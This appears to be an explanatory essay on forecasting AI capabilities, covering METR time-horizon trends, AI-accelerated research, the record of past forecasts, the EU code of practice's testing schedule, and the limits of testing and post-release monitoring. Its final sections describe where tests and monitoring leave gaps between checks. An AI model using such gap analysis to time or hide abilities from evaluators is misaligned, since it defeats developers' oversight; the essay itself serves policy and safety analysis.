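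The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. This is expected if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. But if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

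A threefold rise does not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular beyond 30 minutes, so the trend is easier to interpret for recent models than for older ones.

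### What could break the trend

Growth could speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR also estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this, and they brought forward to 2027 their forecasts of when AI will surpass the best human AI researchers. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would grow tenfold in six months instead of threefold.

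People outside the company cannot check most of the evidence for this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

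Growth could also slow, and Bengio and colleagues mention shortages of data or energy as possible causes. They consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030.

Measurements may become unreliable before the trend ends. By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, ran into this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), when checking a forecast from January 2026. Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for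 that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible both with almost no progress since the previous best model, at about five hours, and with a horizon well above Cotra's range.

METR has since introduced harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. That is within Cotra's range, but the forecast was about the old tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

The trend may also not apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that at 80 per cent reliability the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those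 on the companies' real work.

METR would accept part of this criticism, since it warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messy ones. A constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. If that continues, METR's doubling time will overstate how quickly tests of practical work go out of date. The doubling time could still be a good guide for abilities close to METR's tasks, such as finding security flaws in software.

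### How broad forecasts have fared

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so knowing that it will triple does not show which new abilities a model will have. The recent record of AI forecasts suggests how much harder it is to predict a single ability than a broad measure.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

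| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
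| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The forecasts of revenue, use at work and time horizon were wrong by less than a factor of two, or by less than a year, but the forecasts about mathematics were wrong by years or decades. Todd did not expect a FrontierMath score of 97 per cent until 2030, and that forecast was more optimistic than most. He gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

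Broad measures have an advantage because unexpectedly fast progress in one ability can offset slow progress in another. Average test scores vary little between seeds for the same reason. Still, the comparison is rough because it rests on a handful of forecasts, and a forecast for 2054 has far more room for error than one for the end of next year. The two worst misses were also both about mathematics, which improved exceptionally fast, so the errors may have been smaller for other single abilities.

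The errors also had a common cause, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share. Todd also gives a more technical reason for the errors. A rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20, so someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will be surprised even if underlying progress is steady.

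Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People who conclude from the last 18 months that every forecast about AI is too cautious could easily make forecasts that are too bold.

### When developers have to test

Official bodies do not assume that anyone can forecast new abilities reliably. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the review by Bengio and colleagues found that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. The review also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

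Most rules about when to test are voluntary. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. The most detailed public rules on timing are in the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models and specifies what a signatory's framework must contain.

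| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| At trigger points throughout a model's life | Run lighter tests, which may be automated |
| Before putting a model on the market | Complete a full risk assessment |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the assessment | Update the assessment |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Send the EU's AI Office an updated report |
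| At least every 12 months | Review the framework itself |

Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. They can depend on factors such as time, computing power, the stage of development or the tools a model can use. This flexibility helps because no single trigger covers every way a model can improve. Testing whenever training compute doubled would keep up if training sped up, but it would miss gains from post-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an increasingly important source of progress.

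The six-month limit is less lax than the threefold growth in time horizons suggests, because a company has to assess a new model before selling it, however recently it tested the last one. The limit mainly matters for models already on the market, whose users may find better prompts or build better tools. It does not apply if nothing relevant has changed or if a more capable model will replace the old one within a month. The larger gap comes before release, when a company may use a new model internally for some time after only the lighter tests, unless the results of those tests require a full assessment.

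The code also requires forecasts. For each major risk, a company sorts models into tiers, mainly by what they can do, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and it may draw on surveys and on estimates made with other companies. A tier usually concerns a particular dangerous ability, and forecasts of particular abilities have recently been the least accurate. The code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for later improvements, tests that failed to bring out an ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

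Companies must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". This is the only kind of test in the code that could reveal, before release, a behaviour nobody has thought of, although a tester still has to recognise it as a problem.

### Whether monitoring comes in time

One can argue that nobody needs to forecast abilities if developers test often enough. They can set a warning level below the dangerous one and stop to add safeguards when a model reaches it. Suppose a horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous. If developers test every six months and the horizon grows 3.2 times between tests, they would have to act at about 32 hours. If they test every three months, they could wait until about 56. More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, so developers restrict fewer models that would have been harmless.

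Monitoring after release can also detect much rarer behaviour than any realistic test beforehand. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses, it will occur about every 15 minutes in a system used a million times a day. If someone notices it, the developers can correct the model or withdraw it. The code requires companies to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm.

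The argument for monitoring depends on growth between tests following the trend. If the doubling time halved, the warning level for six-monthly tests would fall from 32 hours to 10, and a model might pass the new level before developers learned that growth had sped up. A margin based on an average also gives little protection against a single ability that appears suddenly. Signals inside the model might give earlier warning, but so far researchers have tested them mainly on small models, where some raised false alarms.

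Monitoring also fails when the first case is a disaster. A wrong answer about car maintenance does limited harm, and a developer can correct the model after seeing a few such answers. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the developer may not find out until the weapon has been used. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop people who have already downloaded its weights from using their copies.

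Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". How long it is reasonable to wait depends on whether the harm can be undone. Frequent monitoring is probably enough for harms that are small, visible and reversible, and it avoids relying on forecasts with a poor record. For the worst harms, developers have to act before anyone has observed the behaviour. In 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.
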